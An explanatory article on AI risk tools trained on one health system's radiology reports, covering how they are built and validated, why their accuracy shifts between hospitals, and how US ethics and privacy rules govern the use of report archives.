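# AI risk tools trained on one health system's radiology reports: external validity, assurance evidence and data governance

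## What report-based risk tools are and how they are judged

A report-based risk tool is software that estimates a patient's risk of a disease or a bad outcome from the text of their radiology reports, alone or with other data from their record. Developers now usually build these tools around a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from large amounts of text. Developers often work within one health enterprise, a group of hospitals and clinics under one management, usually with a shared electronic record system. In that case, the reports, outcomes and test patients all come from the same archive.

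A good test result from such an archive does not show whether the result holds in other hospitals and in later years. It also leaves open what evidence regulators, hospitals and clinicians should want before anyone uses the tool on patients, and what ethics rules and privacy law let developers do with the reports.

### The report and the archive

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images, and they write up each examination in a fairly fixed order. *How to Read Your Chest CT Report*, a patient guide that committees of the Radiological Society of North America and the American College of Radiology (ACR) last reviewed in July 2026, describes the parts of a report on a chest CT scan. The history, also called the indication, follows the date and type of exam and gives the reason for the scan. The guide's sample patient is a 64-year-old man with a past lung cancer and a new cough.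 The comparison section lists earlier scans, and the technique section records how staff made the new one. The findings section describes each region of the body. The impression summarizes the most important points and may recommend a next step. In the sample, this is an MRI of a new 2 cm spot in the liver to check that the cancer has not spread.

Much of the information in a radiology report is useful for estimating risk, and not all of it comes from the image. The indication shows what the referring doctor already suspected, and the recommendation shows how worried the radiologist was.

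Omissions are harder to use. *Enhancing clinician and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a review of six guidelines for radiologists, found that only three recommend reporting normal findings, so when a report doesn't mention an organ, the organ may have looked normal or the radiologist may just not have commented on it. Reports also leave out important details, which a text tool cannot recover. *Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care* followed 23,789 patients whose CT scans showed a lung nodule (a small rounded spot) of 9 to 30 mm. For 91% of them, the radiologist had not specified whether the nodule was solid or hazy, which is related to the chance of cancer.

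The ACR's *Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (revised 2025) reserves interpretation for physicians, including those in training, but software has begun to produce first drafts of reports. Hartsock, Koutsoubis and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI in Radiology*, describe many models that draft chest X-ray reports and fewer that handle CT, and the company Harrison.ai presents its own drafting model in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026). If radiologists come to edit machine drafts instead of dictating, the wording of reports will change, and a risk tool trained on older reports depends on that wording.

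The same ACR document calls for a final report after every examination and for a retrievable copy in the patient's record. This is guidance, not law, but the practice explains why archives grow so large. For chest CT, only one kind of examination, Hendrix, Rutten and colleagues (2023), in *Trends in the incidence of pulmonary nodules in chest computed tomography*, counted 9,955 scans in 2008 and 20,476 in 2019 at two Dutch hospitals. Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, ran a language model over the complete archive of one Munich university hospital, 2,186,982 reports from 2010 to 2025, and turned 96.5% of them into structured records. The model processed 1,258 reports an hour on a single graphics processor, a pace at which the whole archive takes about ten weeks, so volume is no longer much of an obstacle.

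### From archive to score

Once an ethics committee has approved the use of the records, the developers choose which patients to include. To distinguish malignant from benign kidney tumours before surgery, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Prediction of Renal Tumor Malignancy From Radiology Reports*, started with more than 60,000 University of Florida patients with kidney-related conditions and ended with 967 who met every criterion. The choice of patients determines how common the outcome is in the data. In the study of 9 to 30 mm nodules, 9.9% of patients had a lung cancer diagnosis within 27 months. Fuglsang, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Pulmonary nodules in Denmark*, included patients with nodules of any size, of whom 4.7% had a lung cancer diagnosis within 24 months.

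Each patient then needs an index date, the date on which the tool would have made its estimate. The tool may use only information from that date or earlier. Fan and colleagues used the date of the first tumour diagnosis and took the latest CT report before it. Developers working backwards through a finished record can easily include later information. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model for use before an operation, which cannot use anything recorded during or after it.

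Even a report with the right date can cause label leakage, where information in the input already discloses the outcome and so inflates the test result. In *LUNG-KGMM*, Yang, Li and Cao (2026) built a research model that estimates the risk of lung cancer one to six years ahead from chest X-ray reports, the X-rays themselves and other record data. They excluded patients with earlier lung cancer and deleted words for cancer diagnoses, staging and treatment from the reports, but kept nodules, measurements and follow-up recommendations. They acknowledge that the reports still reflect some of the radiologist's suspicion, because removing every trace of it would also remove legitimate warning signs.

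Developers then look up the outcome in the patient's later record. Fan and colleagues lacked pathology reports for many patients, so they relied on billing-style diagnosis codes and required two on different dates. A health system's own record can also miss cancers diagnosed elsewhere, so a patient who moves away before diagnosis looks healthy. Hendrix and colleagues avoided this by linking their scans to the national cancer registry. Yang and colleagues left out any year for which they had no follow-up, so that missing data did not count as good health.

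Training adjusts the model until its estimates fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. Developers hold back some patients for testing. In the Florida study, they held back a fifth of the patients.

The model outputs a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before a clinician acts. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, derive this threshold by weighing the harm of a missed case against the harm of a false alarm. Acting at a 10% risk means accepting up to nine false alarms for each true case, which makes sense only if catching a case does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm. Fan and colleagues instead chose the threshold that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, two measures defined below. Van Calster and colleagues reject that method because it weighs the two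 equally, and the harm of a missed cancer rarely equals that of an unnecessary work-up. In the last step, the score appears on a clinician's screen, where the law may count the software as a medical device.

### Extraction, prediction and images

AI tools for radiology reports do two different tasks. Extraction recovers what the radiologist wrote, while prediction estimates something the radiologist did not write, such as a diagnosis the following year. Hendrix and colleagues used keyword rules to extract mentions of nodules. In 200 test reports, the rules found 62 of the 66 that mentioned a nodule and correctly excluded 128 of the 134 that did not. Anyone can check an extraction result by reading the report, but checking a prediction requires knowing what happened to the patient.

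The word "risk" can refer to a guideline category as well as a predicted outcome. In *Leveraging Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Interpretable Pancreatic Cystic Lesion Feature Extraction*, Rasromani, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained models to extract the features of pancreatic cysts from reports, with 97 to 98% accuracy, and then sorted the cysts into a guideline's risk categories. The sorting agreed with radiologists about as well as radiologists agreed with each other. This is good evidence that the software applied the guideline correctly, but it doesn't show which cysts became cancer. The paper cites studies in which no such guideline achieved both high sensitivity and high specificity for malignancy.

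A programme at Assuta Medical Centers in Israel also uses extraction, although its purpose is to catch cancer early. *Natural Language Processing-Assisted Incidental Pulmonary Nodule Evaluation Program* (Shenholz, Hod and colleagues, 2026) describes software that flags a chest CT report when a phrase suggesting a suspicious nodule occurs together with a phrase recommending further work-up. A thoracic oncologist then looks at the images.

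Extraction is the more mature of the two jobs, but it is not always reliable. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), a test of fast models that answer in a single pass, reports strong results on extraction and lower accuracy on tasks that need clinical judgement. But accuracy was only 0.78 for extracting the size-and-invasion stage of a lung tumour from CT reports. Extraction errors matter to prediction because many tools include an extraction step. In the Florida study, one language model extracted lesion size, position and other features, with 88.3% accuracy against 500 hand-labelled reports, and a second model based its prediction partly on that output.

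Image-reading tools work from the pixels of the scan, so they can in principle use a feature that the radiologist missed or did not mention. Text tools work from the radiologist's judgement, including its errors, but text is easier to store, move and process than images. Some tools combine sources. *Reasoning Language Model for Personalized Lung Cancer Screening* (Niu and Wang, 2025) describes one that estimates lung cancer risk from both radiology findings and the patient's medical history.

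### An invented lung cancer tool

As a hypothetical example, a health system trains a language model on its own archive of chest CT reports. For each adult whose report mentions a nodule and who has never had lung cancer, the tool estimates the probability of a lung cancer diagnosis within one year of the scan. It flags everyone at 10% or above for review by a lung clinic. The tool's results are also invented, but the cancer frequency comes from a study by Fuglsang and colleagues, in which 3.6% of 43,209 Danish patients (36 per 1,000) were diagnosed with lung cancer within 12 months of a first nodule diagnosis.

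| | Lung cancer within a year | No lung cancer within a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 36 | 964 | 1,000 |

In the Danish figures, the risk had already reached 2.2% at three months, so about three-fifths of the year's cancers were found in that time. Many of those tumours were probably visible on the scan, and the radiologist may have said so in the impression. A tool can score well at predicting one-year risk in such patients while adding little to what the clinician has just read.

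### Measuring performance

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags, here 27 of 36, or 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 891 of 964, or 92%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 27 of 100. The other 73 go through unnecessary appointments, scans and worry.

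PPV falls when the disease is rarer, even if the tool ranks patients just as well. Yang and colleagues flagged the 10% of their test patients with the highest scores and caught 76% of the cancers that developed in the following year. That sensitivity is nearly the same as in the invented example, but the PPV was only 13.5%. Their figures imply that about 1.8% of the patients developed cancer within the year, half the Danish rate, so the PPV is also halved.

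Unlike those three measures, discrimination does not depend on where the threshold is set. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that the tool ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two patients develop cancer, with scores of 30% and 8%, and three do not, with scores of 12%, 5% and 2%. There are six pairs of one patient with cancer and one without. The patient with cancer has the higher score in every pair except 8% against 12%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

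On this scale, Yang and colleagues' model scored 0.873 using report text alone, 0.787 using the X-ray images and 0.743 using the rest of the record, averaged over one-, three- and six-year risk. *Opportunistic Screening for Pancreatic Cancer using Computed Tomography Imaging and Radiology Reports* (2025) also reports that text separated high-risk from low-risk patients better than image features did, and that combining the two worked best. Neither result proves that text is generally the better source. Yang and colleagues took their image features from a ready-made chest X-ray network, and their text score may partly reflect suspicions the radiologist had already written down. In the Florida kidney study, text alone (0.746) did no better than the coded record (0.758), and combining both with the extracted tumour features gave 0.813, on a test set of fewer than 200 patients.

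Van Calster and colleagues stress that there is no AUROC above which a tool becomes useful, because the measure does not reflect the consequences of errors. It also does not reflect the size of the scores. Dividing every score by 100 would leave the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the invented tool would no longer flag anybody.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. Of 100 patients whom the tool gives a 10% risk, about 10 should turn out to have the outcome. Calibration can be good on average but poor at some levels of risk. Riley and colleagues tested a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients whose data had not been used to build it. The AUROC was a respectable 0.81, and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction. But the model overestimated risk when its predictions were above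 20%, and doctors are most likely to act on those predictions. Riley and colleagues therefore call for a calibration curve across the whole range of predictions, which many published studies leave out.

### Four kinds of validation

External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds for other places, patients or periods. How well a test measures it depends on where the test patients come from.

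Internal validation tests a model on held-out patients from the same source as the training data. For the invented tool, these could be a random fifth of the enterprise's patients from the same years. Because the same radiologists wrote their reports and the same clerks coded their diagnoses, the test can detect whether the model has merely memorised its training cases, but little else. Temporal validation uses later patients from the same institution, such as those scanned in the year after training ended, by which time staff, scanners and report templates may have changed.

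External validation uses patients from an institution that supplied no training data. Yang and colleagues trained one version of their model on MIMIC, a public set of de-identified records from a Boston hospital, and tested it, without retraining, on patients from Xiamen in China. This version reached an AUROC of 0.750. A version they trained in Xiamen on the same types of input reached 0.919 on Xiamen patients. The change from English to Chinese reports makes this an extreme case of dataset shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on.

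Authors use these terms differently. Van Calster and colleagues count a later time period as external validation, so a test can be called "external" even if it uses only data from the hospital where the tool was developed. Riley and colleagues more helpfully distinguish reproducibility, which is performance in a similar population and setting, from transportability, which is performance in a deliberately different one. Some developers now plan the whole sequence of tests in advance. *An AI-Assisted Tool to Predict Continuous Glucose Monitor Adherence in Children*, a protocol for a diabetes tool in Oman, sets out tests on a held-out fifth of the data, then on patients who enrol at least three months after the developers freeze the model, and then at two sites in neighbouring Gulf countries.

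Local validation tests a tool at the hospital that intends to use it, on that hospital's own patients, before or during use. The *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence*, from the ACR and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), includes local acceptance testing and continued monitoring. For a hospital that buys the invented lung cancer tool from elsewhere, a local test is also an external one. The enterprise that built the tool can test it on its own new patients every year and learn much about whether it still works there, but it would not learn from those tests whether the tool would work anywhere else.

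## How ethics review and privacy law decide which reports can be used

Developers train and test tools inside one health system partly because US law makes that easiest. Two main sets of federal rules govern their use of the reports. The Common Rule (45 CFR 46) protects people studied in research that the federal government conducts or supports. The Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) limits what hospitals, most doctors and health insurers may do with identifiable patient information, whoever funds the project. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has further rules for testing medical devices on people.

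### When the use of a report is human subjects research

The Common Rule took its present form in 2017 and 2018, and a final rule from the Department of Health and Human Services, HHS (2024), contains no substantive amendments. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information, such as a medical record. Information is identifiable if the investigator knows whose it is or could readily find out. A team that uses named radiology reports to build a tool for future patients is therefore doing human subjects research, even if nobody on the team meets a patient.

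Patients who have died are not human subjects, which matters for tools that predict death, but HIPAA protects their records for 50 years after death. Research on coded records, in which a number replaces the name and someone other than the researcher holds the key, can also fall outside the definition of human subjects research, but only under the limited conditions in HHS guidance (2018).

Much of the remaining research is exempt. Section 104(d)(4) exempts secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose, if it meets any one of four criteria. Two of these matter most for a hospital archive. The first requires investigators to record the information so that they cannot readily identify anyone, and not to contact or re-identify the patients. A spreadsheet of nodule sizes easily meets this criterion, but the full text of a report meets it only after the identifying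 details are removed. The second, which lawyers call the HIPAA exemption, applies if investigators only collect and analyse identifiable health information and HIPAA already regulates that use.

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), a panel of volunteer experts that advised HHS, examined the limits of this exemption in *Recommendations on the Interpretation and Application of §_.104(d)(4) the “HIPAA Exemption”* (2017). Under HIPAA, "use" happens inside a covered entity, which is a provider, insurer or claims clearinghouse that HIPAA regulates. Passing information to anyone outside is "disclosure". A radiologist and a data scientist who work for the same hospital can rely on the exemption. SACHRP contrasts them with a hospital physician who shares records with an economics professor elsewhere in the same university. HIPAA does not bind the professor, so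 the project loses the exemption. It would also lose the exemption if the physician shared the records with a computer scientist whom HIPAA does not bind.

An AI company cannot solve this just by signing a HIPAA contract as the hospital's "business associate". In SACHRP's reading, the company must also do work that HIPAA recognises as a business associate's, such as de-identifying records, and the research may use only the data the hospital shared for that work.

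When no exemption applies, an institutional review board (IRB) must approve the study. An IRB has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one from outside the institution. Researchers normally need each subject's informed consent, but the board can waive it if the study meets five conditions:

- The research poses no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine examination.
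- The researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver.
- If they want identifiable information, they could not practicably do the work without it.
- The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the subjects will receive further information afterwards.

Archive studies usually meet the conditions for a waiver of consent easily, because asking hundreds of thousands of former patients for permission is impractical. But the board cannot waive consent for a patient who was asked for broad consent to future research on their records and refused.

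### What HIPAA allows

An exemption from the Common Rule leaves HIPAA in force. A hospital that wants to use identifiable reports for research generally needs each patient's written authorization, or a waiver from an IRB or a narrower committee called a Privacy Board. To qualify for a waiver, the study must pose minimal risk to privacy and must need both the waiver and the information to be practicable. The researchers must also plan to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as the research allows, and give written assurances against most other reuse. Destroying the identifiers early protects patients, but it prevents researchers from later finding out, for example, which patients developed cancer within five years.

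HIPAA also allows hospitals to share reports without authorization or a waiver. One way is to create a limited data set, which leaves out names, record numbers and other direct identifiers but can keep dates and towns. The recipient signs a data use agreement that restricts who may use the data and for what, and promises not to identify or contact anyone. De-identification goes further and takes the data out of the Privacy Rule, provided it meets one of two standards. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must not know of any way to identify a patient from what is left. Under expert determination, a person with suitable statistical training determines and documents that the risk of identification is very small.

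| Route | What the data may keep | Main drawback for a risk tool |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of authorization | Whatever the approved study needs, including names and exact dates | The hospital must account for disclosures to outsiders |
| Limited data set | Dates, ages, towns and postcodes | The recipient cannot match patients to a cancer registry by name |
| Safe Harbor | Years, states and ages up to 89 | Exact dates disappear |
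| Expert determination | Whatever the expert accepts | The finding depends on the particular data and recipient |

Losing dates is a serious problem for prediction, because a one-year risk is meaningless unless the developers know when the year began. Developers can replace dates with intervals. In *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports*, Park, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) used University of Washington reports with placeholders in place of dates, and gave their models the number of days between consecutive reports.

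Free text complicates all of these routes except the waiver. A database stores the date of birth in a column that is easy to delete, but identifying details can be scattered through a report. The indication may mention the patient's employer, the comparison section lists the dates of earlier scans, and the last line may record a telephone call to a relative. Software has to find these details, and it can both delete clinical information and miss identifiers. It may take "Hodgkin" for a surname and delete a diagnosis, or take "image 4/32" for a date. Missed identifiers are worse for the patient. Park and colleagues drew on 7 million reports that a neural network had de-identified. If such a program missed something in one report in a thousand (an invented rate), 7,000 reports would still contain an identifier, and there would be too many reports to check by hand.

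The last of the 18 categories is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. This could include an unusual injury that was in the local news, which a program that looks for names and numbers may miss. SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) called the value of de-identification questionable because people can now combine data from many sources. State law can add limits. As SACHRP noted in 2017, California generally forbids disclosing HIV records without the patient's written authorization, and the indication on a chest CT report may well mention HIV.

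In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection but lets researchers use them without consent where EU or national law provides for it and suitable safeguards are in place. National laws differ, so a study that needs no consent in one country may need it in another. The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, will add a common procedure. From March 2029, researchers and companies will be able to apply to a national health data access body for a permit to use health records for purposes that include training and testing algorithms. They will work in a secure computing environment on data that are anonymous or carry codes instead of names, and they may export only results that contain no personal data. Patients will have a right to opt out, with some exceptions.

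### Quality improvement, research and device testing

When a hospital checks and adjusts its own services, HIPAA classes this quality improvement as "health care operations", which need no authorization from patients. The Common Rule applies only if the work is also research. Suppose a hospital runs the invented lung cancer tool on last year's patients to decide whether to switch it on. This looks like quality improvement if the staff want to know only whether the tool works there, but like research if they also want to show other hospitals that it works. An intention to publish does not by itself make the work research, since people also publish accounts of ordinary service improvements.

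HIPAA and the Common Rule can classify the same project differently, although they define research in the same words. According to the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections, classification under HIPAA depends on an activity's primary purpose, whereas the Common Rule applies if research is any of its purposes. A local validation that is mainly for the hospital's benefit but partly for science can therefore be health care operations under HIPAA and research under the Common Rule. The Common Rule's HIPAA exemption covers this combination, so the project may avoid full board review.

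In 2022 SACHRP took a stricter view of AI. The committee accepted some developers' argument that collecting data only to train or validate an algorithm is not research, but only where the algorithm will never leave the original dataset. If the developers mean to apply it to a wider population or to future data, the committee regarded the work as equivalent to developing a laboratory test and wanted the same oversight. Taken literally, this would cover nearly every hospital that tests a risk tool before using it, because such a tool is always meant for future patients. The view was only advice, though, and hospitals still have considerable room to call a local test quality improvement. Doing so saves time but probably also keeps many results from reaching other hospitals.

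FDA rules apply whether or not the government funds a study, and they have no equivalent of the HIPAA exemption. In title 21, part 50 covers consent, part 56 covers review boards, and part 812 covers investigational devices. A test of a report-based tool is a device investigation when the software is legally a medical device, the study aims to determine its safety or effectiveness, and the study has subjects. Part 812 defines a subject as a person on whom, or on whose specimen, investigators use the device, or a person who serves as a control. This definition clearly covers a trial in which the tool's score affects a patient's care. It is less clear how it applies to a retrospective test on an archive, because a stored radiology report, unlike leftover blood, is not obviously a specimen.

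Part 812 exempts most tests of a diagnostic device if they are non-invasive and clinicians confirm any result by an established method before relying on it. A silent trial, which runs the tool on current patients but hides the output from their clinicians, should normally qualify, as should a live trial in which a flag only sends the patient to a lung clinic for the usual tests. But if a doctor cancels a follow-up scan because the score is low, nobody has confirmed that score, and the sponsor must judge whether the study could seriously endanger its subjects. If it could, the sponsor needs approval from both FDA and an IRB. Otherwise, IRB approval and a shorter list of duties are enough, unless the IRB disagrees with the sponsor's judgement.

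Since January 2024, FDA regulations have let institutional review boards waive consent for minimal-risk investigations. When SACHRP wrote in 2017, such waivers relied on enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA had said it did not intend to enforce the consent requirement. A board must still review the study even if it waives consent.

### Four ethics statements

Most papers in this field cover ethics in a few sentences, which can hide very different arrangements. The following four studies relied on permissions that developers of report-based risk tools also use, although none of them built such a tool in the strict sense.

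Park and colleagues had IRB approval and a waiver of consent, which allowed two medical students to read and label 6,393 de-identified reports from 586 patients to record whether each patient had received the follow-up scan a radiologist had recommended. The team could also run GPT-4o, a commercial language model, on the reports, and did so in a HIPAA-compliant computing environment.

In *MonteRET*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) used 24,128 public scans to train a model that drafts chest CT reports, then tested it on 82 scans from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. Weill Cornell's review board approved the use of the local scans, reports and clinical information and waived consent, which made this very small external test possible. After removing identifying information, the team used a commercial model through a cloud service to put the reports into a uniform layout. They then checked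 the results by hand, which is feasible for 82 reports but not for a whole archive.

*Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (Flamholz, Tracy and colleagues, 2026) had no ethics board review. The company Zephyr AI trained the model on more than 500,000 patient histories from a commercial database that joins health records to insurance claims. The data had been de-identified by expert determination, and the supplier's data use agreements governed access. The team states that the work is not human subjects research and also that it is exempt under section 104(d)(4). These are different categories, because exempt research still involves human subjects. In practice, neither needs full board review, but the exemption for de-identified records legally requires investigators not to re-identify anyone. If the work is not human subjects research, that restriction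 has to come from the contract. The team names no official or board as having made the determination. In 2017 SACHRP, the federal advisory committee on human research protections, considered it less than ideal for researchers to decide for themselves whether they qualify for the HIPAA exemption.

*Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on public data, including the Boston hospital's MIMIC chest X-ray collection. The hospital's review board approved the original data collection and waived consent, and the published version meets the Safe Harbor standard. Users must still complete training in human subjects research and sign a data use agreement with PhysioNet, which distributes the data. The team also used 22 examinations from a hospital in Dalian, China. It describes these as de-identified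 but names no board that approved their use. It has not released the examinations, citing institutional governance and privacy restrictions.

Public data are the most useful for external validation because a team on another continent can use them without negotiating with the hospital. This allowed Yang and colleagues to train on Boston records and test in Xiamen. But people using public data cannot add what the hospital left out, and they cannot match patients to a cancer registry without names and true dates.

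### Effects on the tool

These rules favour retrospective studies. A study cannot change care that has already happened, so the main risk to subjects is a loss of privacy, which a review board can readily judge minimal. Temporal validation is nearly as easy because, as SACHRP points out, the HIPAA exemption also covers records that enter a database after the study begins. A team can therefore keep testing its model on each new year's reports.

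Adding a second hospital makes the study harder. SACHRP concluded that two covered entities can share identifiable records and keep the exemption, but the first must have patients' authorization or a waiver for the disclosure and must keep an account of it. The committee also considered a hypothetical in which ten institutions pool their records and one loses a laptop containing all of them. That institution would apparently have to notify every patient of the other nine. Those patients would never have heard of the study and would wonder why an unfamiliar hospital had their records. A hospital's lawyers could reasonably prefer not to share its reports.

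The Common Rule generally requires a single IRB to review federally supported research conducted at several US institutions, which removes one obstacle to larger studies. This requirement doesn't change HIPAA's rules on disclosure, and each institution remains responsible for its own subjects.

Keeping the reports within one enterprise also limits what developers know about outcomes. Park and colleagues searched all later imaging reports in the same radiology system and found no qualifying follow-up for 28.7% of the patients. Some of those patients may have had the scan elsewhere, but this archive could not show that. The commercial database that Flamholz and colleagues used includes insurance claims, which can track a patient across hospitals. But it supplies facts that software extracted from clinical notes, not the radiologist's own wording, which a report-based tool needs. It can therefore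 be hard for developers to get both full report text and complete outcomes for the same patients.

Other researchers usually cannot see the reports, so they cannot look for label leakage or check how the developers chose the patients. Flamholz and colleagues released their code and an artificial dataset, and offer the trained model on request. Sharing a model trained on full report text is riskier because the model can memorise passages from the reports.

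### What approval does not cover

To approve a study under section 111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, an IRB must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, including the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Under the same section, the board should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among those risks. HHS's text gives effects on public policy as an example. IRB approval therefore doesn't mean that the board has checked whether the tool is safe.

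In a retrospective study, a tool's missed cancers and false alarms harm no subject, because the patients have already received their care. The errors would harm later patients if a hospital started using the tool, but most ethics boards would probably treat that harm as outside their remit. A board reviewing a live trial has to consider the same errors, because they could harm the trial's subjects. Approval of a live trial is therefore stronger evidence of safety than approval of a retrospective study, but only under the conditions of that trial.

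Section 111(a)(2) also treats benefits and harms unequally. A board may count a tool's value to future patients but not the harm it might do them. SACHRP criticised this imbalance and argued that AI research benefits from it, because the most important harms fall on groups. If a tool systematically underestimates risk in one ethnic group, for example, no individual subject in the original study is worse off. The committee expected most boards to read the section as excluding such harms from their decisions.

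Boards have some influence over quality, because they must consider whether a study selects subjects equitably and whether its procedures fit sound research design. But they do this before the study starts, when there are no results to judge. Under the expedited procedure, which SACHRP thought would suit most AI research that needs review, one experienced member can approve a study alone. Yearly review is not normally required after expedited approval, or once only data analysis remains, so the board may never learn whether the model was well calibrated.

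### Should boards do more?

Calls for change grew in 2022. PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research* (2022), a post on the blog of an association for research ethics professionals, suggested that AI might force a rethink of oversight for all research. The World Privacy Forum (2022), a privacy research group, told SACHRP that the Common Rule needed explicit interpretation for AI. In the first version of its advice, from July 2022, SACHRP reported that it could not agree on a short background account of AI. It added the comparison with laboratory tests in October.

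SACHRP concluded in its final advice that much AI research follows the rules without adequately protecting people. It asked HHS to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable", a review that the Common Rule requires at least every four years and that the committee said was overdue. It also asked HHS to create ways for affected groups to give their views, and to weigh the likely benefits and harms to those groups when deciding which AI projects to fund. Under this last proposal, the funder would consider long-range effects and the review boards' remit would stay the same. The committee's reading list includes a similar scheme at one university, which requires researchers to reflect on a project's ethics before they receive funding.

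More modestly, boards could add questions about AI to their application forms, such as who will use the tool and which patients are missing from the data. This would take few resources and would make developers write down an intended use early. The questions would not apply to exempt studies unless the institution also required the form for those.

There is a good case against giving ethics boards much more say over a study's distant consequences. Boards are not required to have a member who understands calibration or dataset shift, and the outside experts they can invite cannot vote. A board that could reject a study because of its distant consequences could also block research whose findings might be politically unwelcome. SACHRP itself objected that many of the harms extend far beyond one institution, so leaving them to individual boards would create a patchwork in which some patients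 are better protected than others. The most serious difficulty seems to be timing. At the start of a retrospective study, even an expert board could not say whether the tool will be safe at another hospital, because the evidence does not yet exist. Regulators and the hospitals that plan to use the tool are better placed to judge that later.

Federal capacity to settle these questions has since shrunk. HHS terminated SACHRP on March 31, 2025, according to the department's *SACHRP Committee* page. The committee had pressed HHS to carry out the regular re-examination of identifiability that the Common Rule still requires. *HHS Cuts Impacting Human Subject Research* (Bourque and Hesse, 2025) lists AI among the subjects of the committee's recent guidance. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that the HHS office that oversees IRBs also fell that spring to about 10 of the roughly 40 staff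 it would have at full staffing.

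## Why a model's accuracy changes between hospitals

Privacy rules make it hard to share radiology reports, so a risk tool that uses them is usually trained on data from one health system. That data reflects the system's patients, radiologists and follow-up clinics. If any of these differ at another hospital, the tool's accuracy can change even though the software is the same.

In *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) trace the loss of accuracy at new sites to 1961, when Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease, which then failed on outside data. They define a site as a place and a time, so the same hospital a few years later is a new site. Some failures come from developers' mistakes, such as overfitting, where a model relies on patterns that occur in the training data only by chance. Others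 come from real differences between hospitals. Lasko and colleagues suspect these differences cause many of the failures, but they knew of no experiment that had measured the proportion.

### Types of dataset shift

Let X be the report and Y the outcome, such as a lung cancer diagnosis within a year. A risk tool estimates P(Y|X), the probability of the outcome given the report. Dataset shift means that the joint distribution of X and Y is different at the new hospital. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes five types of shift for medical images that, with small changes, also apply to reports.

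| Shift | What differs at the new hospital | Example in chest CT reports |
|---|---|---|
| Population | The mix of patients, while a given report still means the same risk | More young non-smokers with tiny nodules |
| Prevalence | How common the outcome is, while reports within cases and within non-cases look the same | Five times as much lung cancer |
| Manifestation | How the disease appears | More cancers that show up as small, hazy nodules |
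| Acquisition | How staff record the same anatomy | A sharper scanner or a new report template |
| Annotation | How someone decides that a patient had the outcome | Biopsy results instead of billing codes |

Other papers use different names, and they use them inconsistently. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses "label shift" to mean a change in how common the outcome is, whereas *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2020) uses it to mean a change in the relationship between inputs and outcome.

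The types of data shift that can occur between hospitals depend partly on whether a model's input causes the outcome or the outcome causes the input. Both can happen with radiology reports. A tumour leads the radiologist to describe a mass, and the radiologist's advice to do a biopsy helps produce the recorded diagnosis. Several types of shift can therefore occur together.

### Outcome frequency and case mix

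Suppose the invented lung cancer tool's threshold gives 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals. The outcome occurs in 5% of patients at hospital A and 1% at hospital B.

| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| With lung cancer | 50 | 10 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Without lung cancer | 950 | 990 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 99 |
| PPV | 40/135 = 30% | 8/107 = 7.5% |

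Hospital A's clinic sees between two and three false alarms for each cancer, and hospital B's sees about 12.

The predicted risks will also be too high at hospital B if the tool was well calibrated at hospital A. There is a simple correction, which uses odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

new predicted odds = old predicted odds × (new outcome odds ÷ old outcome odds)

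A 20% risk equals odds of 0.25. The outcome odds are 0.0526 at hospital A and 0.0101 at hospital B, so B's odds are 0.192 times A's. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.192 gives odds of 0.048, or a risk of about 4.6% at hospital B.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. A patient's odds of cancer are the overall odds at the hospital multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often such a report occurs among patients with cancer than among patients without it. If each group's reports follow the same patterns at both hospitals, the likelihood ratio is also the same, and only the overall odds need replacing.

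The same arithmetic applies to the threshold for action. A patient with a 10% score at hospital B has a real risk of about 2.1%, so among patients with that score, a clinic would get about 47 false alarms per cancer instead of the nine it meant to accept. To act at a real risk of 10%, the clinic would have to raise the threshold to an uncorrected score of about 37%.

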